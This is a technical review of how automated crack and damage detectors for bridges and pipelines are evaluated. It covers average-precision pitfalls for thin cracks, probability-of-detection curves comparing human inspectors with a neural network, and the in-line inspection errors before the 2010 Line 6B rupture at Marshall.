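The usual summary of a detector's performance is its *average precision*. The tester chooses one type of damage and a minimum IoU, say 0.5, and lists the program's reports from the highest confidence score to the lowest. A report is correct if its IoU with a real defect of that type is at least 0.5 and no earlier report has matched that defect. Working down the list, the tester calculates precision and recall after each report. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Many researchers use a stricter version, which averages the results at ten minimum IoUs, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The mean over all types of damage is the *mean average precision*, or mAP. Because mAP covers the whole ranked list, it does not measure how the program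 performs at the confidence threshold an inspector has chosen.

Small position errors greatly reduce intersection over union (IoU) for thin shapes. If a mask has the right width *w* but lies *s* pixels to one side along its whole length, its IoU is (*w* − *s*)/(*w* + *s*). A mask one pixel off a crack 3 pixels wide therefore has an IoU of 2/4, or 0.5.

| Width of the defect, in pixels | IoU if the mask is one pixel off | Minimum IoUs passed, of ten |
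|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 7 |
| 30 | 0.94 | 9 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 10 |

A program that found every 3-pixel-wide crack with no false calls, but drew each mask one pixel to the side, would score 100 percent at the lowest of the ten overlap thresholds and zero at the other nine. Its average precision would be 10 percent, even though it would show an inspector where every crack was.

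### The Cracks in the Foundation benchmark

*Cracks in the Foundation* (Farronato, Avogaro and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this kind to date for infrastructure. It uses 12,896 pictures gathered over five years with three European infrastructure owners: the Danish company Sund & Bælt, the Swedish transport agency Trafikverket and the canton of Zurich. Most show concrete bridges. About an eighth come from routine inspections with assorted cameras, and the rest from planned drone flights. Annotators outlined 103,827 defects of six types: cracks, net-cracks (cracks that join into a mesh), cracks with mineral deposits, rust, spalling (concrete that has broken away) and algae. Cracks make up 59 percent of the defects.

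The team used 70 percent of the pictures for training, 15 percent for choosing the best version of each model and 15 percent for the final test. They put all the pictures from one batch, which covers an inspection or part of one, in the same group. The same bridge can still appear in both training and test pictures, though never the same spot on it. The scores may therefore be higher than the models would get on a new bridge.

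The table gives mAP in percent, and average precision for cracks alone, for some of the models. The first three had full training on the benchmark's images. SAM 3 and Qwen3-VL are general models that the team used without this training.

| Model | Boxes, all types | Masks, all types | Boxes, cracks | Masks, cracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RF-DETR small | 36.2 | 18.2 | 38.3 | 1.3 |
| EoMT with DINOv3 | 32.9 | 24.2 | 28.4 | 4.7 |
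| YOLOv26 xlarge | 32.7 | 21.0 | 34.1 | 8.9 |
| SAM 3, given the name of the defect | | 2.0 | | 0.7 |
| SAM 3, given the correct box for each defect | | 34.2 | | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-VL, largest version | 2.4 | | 3.3 | |

The best box score was 36.2 percent and the best mask score was 24.2 percent, but no model scored above 8.9 percent on crack masks. RF-DETR was the best at drawing boxes around cracks but among the worst at outlining them. SAM 3 did poorly on cracks even when the testers supplied the correct box, so its errors in that test came from outlining the cracks rather than finding them.

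Farronato and colleagues conclude that performance is too low for real use, because engineers judge a defect by its exact dimensions. That is persuasive for measuring crack width from a mask, but less so for listing places to inspect, since much of the gap between 38 and 1 could come from errors of a pixel or two. Averaging over ten minimum IoUs mixes small errors of position with outright misses. The scores also don't show how the chance of finding a crack rises with its width, which a probability of detection test would measure.

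The 2 percent scores apply only to the model versions that Farronato and colleagues tested with standard instructions. General models improve quickly, so the scores are poor evidence about newer versions, which need separate tests.

The team also left out every picture that showed no defect. False calls on the sound parts of the remaining pictures still lowered the models' scores. But most pictures in a drone survey of a healthy bridge show no damage, and the benchmark does not measure how many false calls a model would make on them. By the arithmetic above, whether the software saves an inspector any time could depend on that number. The benchmark is also limited because its pictures are European and mostly of concrete, and because the team trained most models on their default settings. Farronato and colleagues add that they cannot tell whether the models are at fault or whether far more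 training data would solve the problem.

The labels in such a benchmark are also human judgements of photographs, not results from a crack gauge or hammer test. Early in the project, several annotators without engineering training marked the same pictures, and their agreement, measured as recognition quality, was 25 percent. Under the usual definition, two people would get that score if each marked 100 defects and only 25 matched. The annotators disagreed mainly about whether a defect was there at all. The team then hired a specialist firm to label the images and had its own reviewers, trained by engineers, check a tenth of each batch. The reviewers initially rejected 8 of the 15 batches, finding up to 49 percent false calls and 42 percent misses in the labels. The team estimates that the final labels contain about 3 percent false calls and 4 percent misses. The remaining doubtful cases were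 mostly dark lines that could be either cracks or shadows.

### What detectors mistake for cracks

Cracks appear in photographs as thin dark lines, as do many harmless marks. Li and colleagues list scratches, water stains and the natural texture of a bridge deck as easy to confuse with early cracks. Reinman and Choi (2025), in *CERBERUS*, demonstrated such errors with simulated inspections. They trained a detector on 861 images, some of real cracks and some computer-generated, and ran it on video of virtual structures. On flat walls it found every crack, but it also labelled graffiti as a crack with high confidence. In a virtual underpass with uneven light and more complicated surfaces, it missed some cracks and labelled ordinary seams and shadows as cracks.

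Real photographs produced similar mistakes. The same detector mistook pipes for cracks, and versions trained on less data wrongly marked a chair leg and parts of a textured wall. Reinman and Choi had not trained any version to ignore such clutter, and they show selected frames without counting the errors. Their work is therefore good evidence of the kinds of mistakes to expect, but not of how often a well-trained product would make them. They suggest including more clutter in the training images. Removing defect-free images before training, as Farronato and colleagues did, discards many examples of it.

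### Fine cracks lost when software shrinks the picture

Detectors often shrink large photographs to a fixed size before processing them. Farronato and colleagues found that a single one of their full-size pictures, which average 16.7 megapixels, could exhaust the 80 gigabytes of memory on a high-end processor. They tried two workarounds. The first, which produced the scores above, cut each picture into overlapping tiles of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels at the original resolution. The second shrank the whole picture until it fitted.

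For the medium version of YOLOv26, average precision for crack boxes was 33.2 percent with tiles and 16.7 percent with shrunken pictures. Shrinking may not account for the whole drop, because cutting pictures into tiles also changes the test by removing some tiny fragments of damage and dividing long cracks into shorter ones. The geometry does support shrinking as a cause, however. When a picture 5,184 pixels wide is shrunk to fit the model's 2,388-pixel input, a crack 2 pixels wide becomes 0.9 of a pixel wide, as if the drone had flown more than twice as far away.

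Crack detail lost when a program shrinks a picture can be recovered from the original file, unlike detail lost by flying too far from the structure. An owner can ask the supplier whether the program cuts pictures into pieces or shrinks them, and can have old pictures processed again.

### Domain shift

*Domain shift* is the difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is used on. *Deep Learning for Crack Detection* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have traditionally trained and tested crack models on a single dataset, which limits how well the models work on other data. Testing across several datasets is recent.

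Part of the shift comes from the camera and the weather. Li and colleagues list changes in lighting, blur from vibration, poor focus, haze, shadows and slanted views. They imitated these conditions during training, for example by blurring some pictures by 3 to 7 pixels and adding artificial shadows to others. Together with focal loss and a change to the network, this raised recall by 3.95 percent. The improvement is modest, and the test pictures came from the same public collection of bridge decks as the training pictures, so the result does not show how well the method would work on another owner's bridges.

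Scores also depend on the image dataset. Attanayake and colleagues tabulate results for RUC-Net, a network that outlines cracks, on three public datasets. Its IoU was 57, 59 and 73 percent, even though its developers had trained it separately for each dataset. If a supplier quotes only the 73 percent, that figure reflects the images as much as the software. It also cannot be compared with the 8.9 percent for crack masks in the European benchmark, which is average precision, a different calculation from IoU.

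### Trials by state transport departments

The Institute for Transportation in Iowa trained a detector for cracks and spalling and tried it on drone pictures for the state's transport department. The researchers report that it improved significantly on traditional inspection, had a low margin of error against field data, and was particularly good at telling fine cracks from the natural lines in concrete. The summary of their findings gives no figures for these claims.

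The Iowa researchers also cite a 2024 study by Saseethar and Narkhede in which a detector reported 30 percent more microcracks on a bridge deck than a team of experienced inspectors. That would be impressive if someone had confirmed that the extra cracks were real, but a detector that mistakes scratches for cracks would also report more than the inspectors.

*Traffic Disruption-free Bridge Inspection Initiative with Robotic Systems* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of inspection robots led by Missouri and funded by seven states. The researchers flew drones at more than 50 bridges and trained a model to find damage in the video. They had only about 700 pictures of bridges for training, including 400 from online sources and some from earthquakes in China and Chile. The model recognises just two groups of damage, one covering cracking and mineral stains and the other covering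 corrosion and related faults. It has no category for spalling or exposed reinforcement, so the researchers identified those defects by hand. One was a patch of broken concrete on a cap beam, about 0.7 by 2 metres, with its steel showing. They rated it "poor", the third of four condition states, which made it one of the worst defects they illustrate. An owner who relied on the model alone would not have learned of it at any confidence threshold.

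Chen and colleagues also built a detector that finds flaws in steel welds from pictures taken by a small crawling robot with a microscope. Its mAP was 83 percent for boxes and 76 percent for masks. Those figures use only the lenient minimum IoU of 0.5, so they are not comparable with the European benchmark. All 741 original pictures came from six welds that the team had made for the purpose. The team reports rotating, flipping and resizing the pictures to enlarge the set before dividing it into training and test groups, so a picture could be in one group and its mirror image in the other. The score shows that the software can recognise flaws in those six welds, but it is weak evidence of how well the software would work on a bridge in use.

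The Missouri-led team compared robotic and manual inspection on access, coverage, time, measurement, reporting and usefulness. The comparison did not include how many defects each method missed or reported wrongly, which is what an owner most needs to know.

In Michigan, Attanayake and colleagues looked for commercial software that could identify the parts of a bridge in inspection photographs and found none. They chose a system by team member Pang-jo Chun of the University of Tokyo. Its damage detector was trained on more than 10,000 pictures and covers 18 types of damage. They demonstrate it on example pictures with confidence scores, but do not report how often it misses damage or makes false calls. Its labels follow Japanese practice, so Michigan would have to adapt them. The team recommends running the detector on the state's stored photographs after further training and testing. Those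 photographs would also show how much its performance changes between Japanese and American bridges.

### Language models that write findings

Some software also writes the inspector's description of the damage. Attanayake and colleagues describe an earlier model, from 2022, that Chun and others developed with 422,290 pictures from Japanese bridge inspections. An experienced inspector judged 69.3 percent of its sentences completely correct and another 24 percent partly correct. The developers added the two and reported 93.3 percent accuracy. The 69.3 percent figure is the safer guide, because a partly correct sentence may name the right beam but the wrong damage.

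In November 2025 the Michigan team also tried two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They uploaded inspection photographs and asked for a list of visible parts and defects, with the label "Not clearly visible" for anything uncertain. The first picture showed a broken concrete curb with visible cracks. GPT-5.1 described the broken area, missed the cracking and mistook the curb for a reinforced concrete bridge rail. It then wrote a paragraph ready for an inspection report, stating that no active cracking was clearly visible.

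The second picture showed a pier with red paint marks that inspectors use to number spans and beams. GPT-5.1 misread "SP-2W", which stands for the second west span, as a note about a spall. It also reported light corrosion on a guardrail that had none, probably because of a shadow, and counted two columns where there were three. When the team asked for boxes around the defects, it drew them in the wrong places. In another test, GPT-5.1 returned an altered version of the photograph, a serious fault if anyone files the picture as evidence.

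Gemini 3 Pro did better. It counted the columns correctly and found one of the cracks in the curb, but it missed a wider one at the edge and described the underside of the deck as hidden when the picture showed it clearly. Both results rest on a handful of pictures without a scored test, and some of the criticism is harsh. For example, the team called it a hallucination when GPT-5.1 listed reinforcing steel as "not clearly visible", although they had asked for that label.

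These errors matter more when a model describes an image in prose than when it draws boxes around damage. If a detector misses a crack, the image has no box there, and an inspector may still notice the crack. A fluent statement that there is no cracking gives the inspector a reason to stop looking. Attanayake and colleagues conclude that a person must still check the output. They also warn that the models can give different answers to the same question at different times, and can lose information retained from earlier sessions when the supplier updates them. A department that tests one version therefore needs to repeat the test after each update.

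## Testing detection against the size of the defect

A *probability of detection* (PoD) curve gives the chance of finding a defect as a function of its size. A bridge owner can use it to see how long a crack must be before an inspection will probably find it, whereas overlap scores only rank one program against another. Aircraft and oil engineers have long used such curves to judge ultrasonic and other tests, and the method works the same way for a person with a flashlight as for a neural network. In reliability calculations, engineers combine the curves with crack growth rates to estimate the chance that a structure fails before anyone notices the crack.

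### From hits and misses to a curve

The organisers of a trial collect specimens with defects of known size and a larger number of sound ones. People or software then inspect the specimens blind, without being told where the defects are. For each crack, the organisers record its true length *a* and 1 for a hit or 0 for a miss. They count false calls separately.

The share of hits in each group of lengths jumps about when the groups are small, so analysts fit a smooth curve through all the records. The usual choice is logistic regression:

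ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁*h*(*a*)

Here *p* is the probability of detection, *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of detection, and *h*(*a*) is either the length or its natural logarithm, whichever fits better. Solving for *p* gives the curve:

PoD(*a*) = 1/(1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁*h*(*a*)))

To choose β₀ and β₁, software tries many pairs of values. Each pair gives every crack in the trial a probability of detection. If that probability is 0.8, a hit on the crack counts 0.8 and a miss counts 0.2. The product of these numbers over all the cracks is the *likelihood*, and the software keeps the pair that makes it largest. In practice it adds logarithms instead of multiplying, where *Y*ᵢ is the 1 or 0 for crack *i*:

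ℓ = Σ [*Y*ᵢ ln PoD(*a*ᵢ) + (1 − *Y*ᵢ) ln(1 − PoD(*a*ᵢ))]

Other pairs fit nearly as well, especially when the trial is small. To draw 95 percent confidence bounds, Kompanets and colleagues keep every pair whose ℓ is within about 3 of the best value (strictly, twice the difference must not exceed 5.99). They draw the curve for each pair and take the highest and lowest values at each length as the bounds. Safety depends on the lower bound. When an engineer says that a method has 90 percent detection with 95 percent confidence at 50 mm, they mean that the lower bound reaches 90 percent at that length.

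### Why 29 out of 29

To show with 95 percent confidence that a method detects at least 90 percent of cracks of a given length, a trial needs at least 29 cracks of that length, and the method must find them all. If the method's true detection rate is 90 percent, its chance of finding all of *n* cracks is 0.9ⁿ. That chance must be below 5 percent, and it is 5.2 percent for 28 cracks and 4.7 percent for 29. If the method misses one crack, the trial needs 46 cracks, and if it misses two, the trial needs 61.

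A good method can easily fail such a test. The last two columns of the table give the chance that it passes.

| Misses allowed | Cracks needed | Chance of passing if it finds 95% of cracks | Chance of passing if it finds 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% | 56% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% | 77% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% | 88% |

Each test covers only one length, so testing five lengths would need at least 145 cracks. A fitted curve needs fewer because a hit on a 40 mm crack also gives some information about 50 mm cracks. Kompanets and colleagues follow the usual advice to use at least 60 samples for such a fit.

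Testing for false calls takes just as many specimens. If a program makes no false calls on 29 sound specimens, the result shows only that its false-call rate is below 10 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes 299 sound specimens without a false call. In a drone survey of several thousand pictures, a 10 percent rate would leave someone with hundreds more pictures to check than a 1 percent rate.

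### How well people find cracks

*Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges* (Campbell, Snyder and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial at Purdue University that the researchers believe was the first statistically significant one of its kind in the United States. They hung pieces of steel girder and plate about 25 feet (7.6 m) above the ground and sent 30 working inspectors up in a lift to examine them at arm's length. The 147 painted specimens contained 70 cracks, from 13 to 137 mm long. Every inspector saw the specimens in the same order and signed an agreement not to discuss them with the others.

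On average, the inspectors took just over four hours and found 46 of the 70 cracks, or 65 percent. The best found 60 and the worst 22. The fitted curve gives a 50 percent chance of detection at a crack length of 1 inch (25 mm) and a 90 percent chance at 5.5 inches (140 mm), which is slightly longer than any crack in the trial. Results varied so much between inspectors that the researchers could not put a 95 percent confidence bound on the length for 90 percent detection. Three inspectors were no more likely to find long cracks than short ones.

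False calls ranged from 14 to 268 per inspector and averaged 90. Inspectors with more false calls did not find more cracks, so the inspectors differed in more than how cautious they were. Detection fell very slightly with each additional year of experience.

Whether inspectors find a crack depends only partly on its length. All 30 inspectors missed an 83 mm crack at the edge of a weld, but 23 of them found the shortest crack, which was at a rivet hole. The researchers had cut the rivet-hole cracks with a wire and grown the others by repeated loading. Inspectors were about 16 percentage points less likely to find the grown cracks. Of the 24 cracks shorter than about 38 mm, 17 were at rivet holes, so the Purdue curve probably overstates how well people find short fatigue cracks.

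Two other parts of the trial went so badly that the researchers stopped them after 11 inspectors. Inspectors who looked up from the ground, some with binoculars, found an average of 4 percent of the cracks, although the girders hid some. Inspectors working at arm's length on unpainted weathering steel found 11 percent, partly because rust was growing over the cracks. Rust would cover cracks less on a real bridge, where traffic keeps opening and closing them.

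For an earlier study of whole bridges, *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001), the Federal Highway Administration had 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies carry out ten tasks on seven bridges. Their condition ratings for the same part of a bridge took up to five different values on a scale from 0 to 9. The study predicts that 68 percent of ratings will fall within one point of the average and 95 percent within two.

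Its results for close inspection look even worse. On a Route 1 bridge in Virginia, 44 inspectors had two hours to examine part of the steelwork from a lift. That part had seven marks that looked like weld cracks, 5 to 30 mm long. The inspectors had 304 chances to report one and did so 12 times, or 3.9 percent. They also made 43 false calls in 7,234 inspections of sound welds. That rate is only 0.6 percent, but there were so many sound welds that only 22 percent of the crack reports were correct.

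The 3.9 percent figure is not a reliable measure of how often people find cracks. *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* reports that the seven marks were probably not cracks, because none responded when the researchers later tested them with dye and magnetic particles. The figure also includes welds that inspectors never looked at, since only 56 percent of inspectors examined more than three quarters of the gusset-plate welds. The same task gave a clearer result for bolts. Three connections had nuts standing at least 4 mm off the plate, and inspectors reported them in 24 percent of 128 chances. On a second, decommissioned bridge, all 42 inspectors noted the failing paint, but only 3 found an implanted crack mark and only 2 found a missing rivet head.

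### A neural network on the same scale

Kompanets and colleagues (August 2026) plotted a neural network's results on the same kind of curve. They used 6,163 photographs that Dutch inspectors had taken from 0.5 to 5 metres away during ordinary inspections of steel bridges. In 239 of them, an inspector had marked the crack's length on the steel, so the researchers knew its true size. They kept those photographs for testing and trained an object detector on most of the rest.

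A detection counted as a hit if the program's box and the annotator's had an intersection over union of at least 0.2, or if at least 80 percent of either box lay inside the other. This loose match is enough for listing places to inspect. But an annotator's box around a slanting crack contains mostly sound steel, and if the program drew a small box around a stain inside it, that would also count as a hit.

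The researchers set the confidence threshold at 0.01, far below the 0.3 or more that a user might choose to avoid cluttering the display. At that setting, the model made false calls in 20 percent of the images and missed 10 percent of the cracks. They accepted the false calls because a person can dismiss one quickly, whereas a missed crack stays in the bridge. They appear to have picked the threshold from the same images they used for the curve, which would make the result look slightly better than it should.

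The fitted curve has β₀ = −1.890 and β₁ = 0.858, with *h*(*a*) = ln *a* and the crack length *a* in millimetres. For a 100 mm crack, the right-hand side of the logistic equation is −1.890 + 0.858 × 4.605 = 2.06, and PoD is 1/(1 + e^−2.06), or 0.89. Doubling a crack's length multiplies the odds of detection by about 1.8.

Kompanets and colleagues compare this curve with two curves for human inspectors. One, from the Purdue trial, has *h*(*a*) = *a*, β₀ = −0.498 and β₁ = 0.0194. The other, from DNV GL (a Norway-based standards company now called DNV), is 1 − 1/(1 + (*a*/37.15)^0.954).

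| Crack length | Neural network | Purdue curve | DNV GL curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mm | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 100 mm | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 300 mm | 0.95 | 0.995 | 0.88 |

The network's detection rate is well above the Purdue curve for short cracks but below it for cracks longer than about 150 mm. The researchers suggest that a photograph of a long crack shows so much of the structure that the network can classify the crack as background.

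They also simulated inspections of bridges with different mixtures of crack lengths and added up the length of the cracks that each method missed. When cracks averaged 118 mm and varied widely, the network missed 9 percent of the total length, compared with 12 percent on the Purdue curve and 22 percent on the DNV GL curve. When cracks averaged 372 mm, the network missed 3.7 percent, compared with 1.7 percent on the Purdue curve and 9.2 percent on the DNV GL curve.

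### Distance from the steel

A single curve hides the effect of the camera's position, so the researchers fitted a second model that includes the image resolution *r*, in pixels per millimetre:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = −3.446 + 0.881 ln *a* + 1.058 ln *r*

The model with *r* fits the data much better than the model without it. Halving the distance doubles *r* and multiplies the odds of detection by about 2.1, a slightly larger effect than doubling the crack's length. The table converts each *r* to a distance using the resolution formula, *r* = 1/(θ*d*), for a camera whose pixels each cover 0.000125 radians.

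| Distance | Pixels per mm | PoD, 25 mm crack | PoD, 100 mm crack | PoD, 300 mm crack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 m | 17 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 2.7 m | 3 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 5.3 m | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 10 m | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| 16 m | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

The last two rows cover distances greater than those in the data, so they rely on low-resolution pictures taken from closer in. Kompanets and colleagues give 7 m as the distance for 1.5 pixels per millimetre, but their formula gives 5.3 m. A flight at 7 m would produce only 1.1 pixels per millimetre, and the PoD for a 25 mm crack would be 0.38 instead of 0.45.

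According to the paper, from less than 3 m the model outperforms human inspectors at every crack length. This is true against the DNV GL curve but not the Purdue curve. At 3 pixels per millimetre, the model's PoD for a 300 mm crack is 0.94, compared with 0.995 on the Purdue curve. In the simulation with cracks averaging 372 mm, the model at that resolution missed about 5 percent of the total crack length, compared with about 2 percent for the Purdue curve.

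The formula also treats flying closer as equivalent to using a camera with more pixels. They may not be equivalent for this program, because it resizes every picture to 1,500 pixels on its longer side before looking for cracks. Flying closer makes the crack fill more of the frame, so the crack still covers more pixels after resizing. Using a camera with more pixels over the same field of view might help very little.

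### Whether the comparison is fair

Human inspectors had already found every crack in the 239 test images, because the measurements relied on their marks. The test therefore contains no cracks that people overlook, such as the three at Purdue that all 30 inspectors missed. Someone had also pointed the camera at each crack, whereas the Purdue inspectors had to search 147 specimens, and a drone that photographs an entire bridge is not aimed at known cracks.

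The inspectors' marks may help the network. Inspectors draw lines at the crack tips, write down the length and sometimes scrape off the paint there, and a network trained on such pictures could learn that these signs accompany cracks. Kompanets and colleagues do not test for this, which they could do by erasing the marks from the test images and running the model again, or by photographing new cracks before anyone marks them. They also chose the training pictures at random, so the network may have trained on other photographs of the bridges in the test images.

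The lengths that inspectors mark on steel are not exact either. In the Purdue trial, inspectors measured girder cracks 0.37 inches (9 mm) too short on average, with a standard deviation of 1.27 inches (32 mm). Random errors in length usually make a fitted detection curve flatter than the true one.

The human curves also have weaknesses. The longest Purdue crack was 137 mm, so the 0.995 at 300 mm is an extrapolation to more than twice that length, as Kompanets and colleagues acknowledge. The curve also gives a 38 percent chance of finding a crack of zero length. The DNV GL curve combines data with expert opinion and comes from DNV's *Probabilistic methods for planning of inspection for fatigue cracks in offshore structures*, a guide for oil platforms and floating production vessels rather than bridges.

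The study's most important gap for a bridge owner is that, like the European benchmark, it does not show how many false calls the software would make on undamaged steel, which fills most of a survey. All 239 images contain a crack, so the 20 percent figure describes only pictures of damaged steel.

The results are good evidence that the network can find short cracks in close, well-aimed photographs, but much weaker evidence that it would find more cracks than an inspector on an unmarked bridge. Kompanets and colleagues recommend using the network together with an inspector. They cite a 2025 experiment on concrete in which an inspector found 90 percent of the cracks with software's help and 60 percent without it.

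### People and machines on the same structure

The comparison is fairer when both methods examine the same structure. In a 2022 field test cited by Kompanets and colleagues, a South Korean team inspected part of a 2 km bridge with a drone and damage-detection software, and two experts inspected the same part from a ladder truck. On a concrete pier, the drone system found everything the experts found, plus one more crack and three patches of efflorescence, the white deposits that water leaves as it seeps out of concrete. Bridge experts confirmed that efflorescence was developing there.

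Kompanets and colleagues write that the software outperformed the human inspector. It did so on the pier, but by only one crack. On the steel span, the experts noted a deformed member that the drone system did not report, because the team had not trained it to recognise deformation. Neither method found any cracks in the steel, so the test provides no evidence about detecting fatigue cracks like those in the Purdue and Dutch studies. Nobody knew in advance what damage the bridge had, so the results would not include a crack that both methods missed. Kompanets and colleagues also cite a 2020 test on concrete bridges that had the opposite result. In that test, the software scored about 90 percent for accuracy but classified most surface irregularities as cracks.

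The Purdue specimens allow a stricter test because the researchers know where every crack is. In *Benchmarking Unmanned Aerial Systems-Assisted Inspection of Steel Bridges for Fatigue Cracks* (Dorafshan, Campbell and colleagues, 2021), four inspectors examined the specimens with a drone, and 19 others later reviewed the videos at a desk. Crack detection was similar to that of the 30 arm's-length inspections, but the arm's-length inspections were more accurate. Campbell's *A Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Steel Bridge Members* reports that results still varied widely between people who used the drone. People did the interpreting in both studies. Running a neural network on the same specimens would allow it to be compared directly with the Purdue inspectors.

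Owners who buy drone inspections seldom have results of this kind. Connor and Capa Salinas (2025), in *Development of an Integrated Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Validation Center*, report that no standard tests exist to verify what inspection drones can detect, so agencies rely on vendors' claims. With funding from ten states and the federal highway agency, they developed tests, including one in a chamber that imitates the tight spaces of a bridge, one in a chamber with changing wind speeds, and a practical field inspection. They advise owners not to use untested technology on their structures.

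## Sizing cracks and corrosion from inside a pipeline

Most long-distance oil and gas pipelines lie underground, where an inspector can reach the steel only by digging. *In-line inspection* (ILI) avoids most of that digging by using instrumented tools that the oil or gas pushes through the pipe. A vendor's software and analysts turn the tool's signals into a list of defects, and the pipeline's operator uses the list to choose where to excavate. If the list gives the wrong depth or type for a dangerous crack, the operator may leave the crack in the ground even though the tool recorded it clearly.

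### What the tools record

*Magnetic flux leakage* tools detect missing metal. Magnets on the tool drive a magnetic field along the pipe that saturates the full thickness of the wall. Where corrosion has thinned the steel, some of the field leaks out, and sensors around the tool record it. Software infers the depth of the corrosion from the strength and shape of the leaked field, according to PHMSA's *Plains Pipeline, LP, Line 901 Crude Oil Release* (2016).

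Tools that run a magnetic field along the pipe are poor at finding narrow lengthwise cracks, which barely disturb the field. Some tools run the field around the pipe instead, but a crack must still be open enough for the field to leak out. Kiefner, Kolovich and colleagues (2012) report in *Track Record of In-Line Inspection as a Means of ERW Seam Integrity* that two vendors give minimum detectable crack widths of about 0.1 and 0.2 mm, and that many seam defects are much tighter.

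An *ultrasonic wall tool* calculates wall thickness from echo times, so it gets no direct reading where the echo does not return to the sensor. An *ultrasonic crack tool* detects sound that lengthwise cracks reflect back at an angle, and a stronger echo suggests a deeper crack. Both tools need liquid to carry sound between the sensor and the steel. The crack tool that Enbridge ran through its Line 6B could detect cracks more than 30 mm long and 1 mm deep, according to NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012).

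Electromagnetic acoustic tools used to look for cracks in gas pipelines need no liquid. *EMAT-C Ultra Technology for Baseline Crack Inspection in Hydrogen Pipelines* (2025), an article from the vendor ROSEN, explains that two effects create the sound in the steel. An alternating current in a steady magnetic field pushes on the metal (the Lorentz force), and magnetism slightly changes the steel's shape (magnetostriction).

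When a crack has grown from the bottom of a corrosion pit, measuring their combined depth takes two tools. The wall tool measures the pit, the crack tool measures the crack, and someone has to add the two depths together.

### From signals to a list of features

The entries on a vendor's list are called *features*. For corrosion, software draws a box around each patch of magnetic leakage, then calculates the corrosion's length, width and depth with formulas the vendor calibrated by pulling the tool through pipe with defects of known size. The depth formula uses both signal strength and the ratio of width to length, so a badly drawn box can also give a wrong depth.

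Next, the software joins neighbouring boxes into clusters, using a rule that the operator usually sets. Plains, the operator of Line 901 in California, left out any box less than 15 percent deep and joined boxes within 25 mm of each other along the pipe or within six wall thicknesses around it. A cluster gets the depth of its deepest box. If the rule joins too few boxes, one long patch of corrosion appears on the list as several short ones, which seem less dangerous.

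For cracks, an analyst also decides what type of defect produced the signal. PII Pipeline Solutions, the vendor that inspected Line 6B, used "crack-like" for a single crack and "crack-field" for a cluster of small ones, the usual sign of stress corrosion cracking. The choice mattered because Enbridge had different excavation rules for the two.

### Line 6B before the rupture at Marshall

Line 6B, a crude oil pipeline from Indiana to Ontario, ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, on July 25, 2010. The split was about 2 metres long and released about 843,000 gallons, partly because the control room did not recognise the rupture for more than 17 hours. The pipe's protective tape had come loose, and water had corroded the steel beneath it. Cracks had started in the corroded areas, grown and joined up. At their deepest, they reached 5.4 mm into a wall originally 6.5 mm thick, or 84 percent of the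 way through.

PII's crack tool had recorded the damage in 2005. Its report listed 7,257 features on the line, six of them on the length of pipe that later broke. One was 1.3 metres (51.6 inches) long, lay where the pipe later ruptured, and had a reported depth of about 12 to 25 percent of the wall thickness. A shorter one, 236 mm long and several metres away, had a reported depth of 25 to 40 percent. Enbridge did not dig up either.

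A junior analyst at PII classified all six features as crack-fields, but a supervisor changed them to crack-like during the final quality check. Enbridge excavated a crack-field if its longest crack exceeded 64 mm or its depth was 25 to 40 percent of the wall thickness. It excavated a crack-like feature only if its depth exceeded 40 percent of the wall thickness or its calculated failure pressure was below the line's test pressure of 796 psi.

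After the accident, PII reexamined the signals and concluded that the junior analyst had been right. The longest crack within the 1.3-metre feature measured 89 mm, so Enbridge would probably have excavated the feature in 2005 if it had been labelled a crack-field. The label also affected the estimated depth. PII's 2005 formula for crack-like features gave 1.6 mm, whereas the formula it developed for crack-fields in 2008 gives 2.3 mm from the same recording.

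The crack tool reported a single wall thickness, 7.2 mm, for the whole length of pipe. PII says this figure was meant to help size the features, not to represent the local wall. Enbridge used it in its strength calculation, which therefore assumed a wall 14 percent thicker than the nominal 6.35 mm. Enbridge had measured the wall with a different tool a year earlier but did not compare the results.

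PII's tool had a stated depth tolerance of ±0.5 mm. Enbridge treated the top of the reported depth range as the true depth, without allowing for tool error.

The crack tool measured depth from the surface next to the crack. If that surface had corroded, the measurement left out the metal already lost. PII told investigators that the corrosion depth must be added to the tool's crack depth, but it had not explicitly told Enbridge this before the accident. In 2004 a wall-thickness tool had found a corroded patch at the same spot, 470 mm long and up to 2.2 mm deep. Enbridge's corrosion and crack teams worked from separate data, and no clear written procedure required them to share it.

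The table applies the last three corrections in sequence to the long feature. The arithmetic is illustrative and uses only figures that Enbridge or PII had in 2005.

| Correction, added to those above it | Depth of damage | Wall thickness | Depth as share of wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Enbridge's figures) | 1.8 mm | 7.2 mm | 25% |
| Use the nominal wall | 1.8 mm | 6.35 mm | 29% |
| Add the tool's tolerance | 2.3 mm | 6.35 mm | 37% |
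| Add the corrosion measured in 2004 | 4.5 mm | 6.35 mm | 71% |

The last row probably overstates the damage, because the deepest corrosion in the patch may not have been at the crack. In the laboratory, NTSB measured only 0.8 mm of corrosion at the deepest part of the crack. Using that figure instead gives 49 percent, still above the 40 percent threshold at which Enbridge excavated crack-like features.

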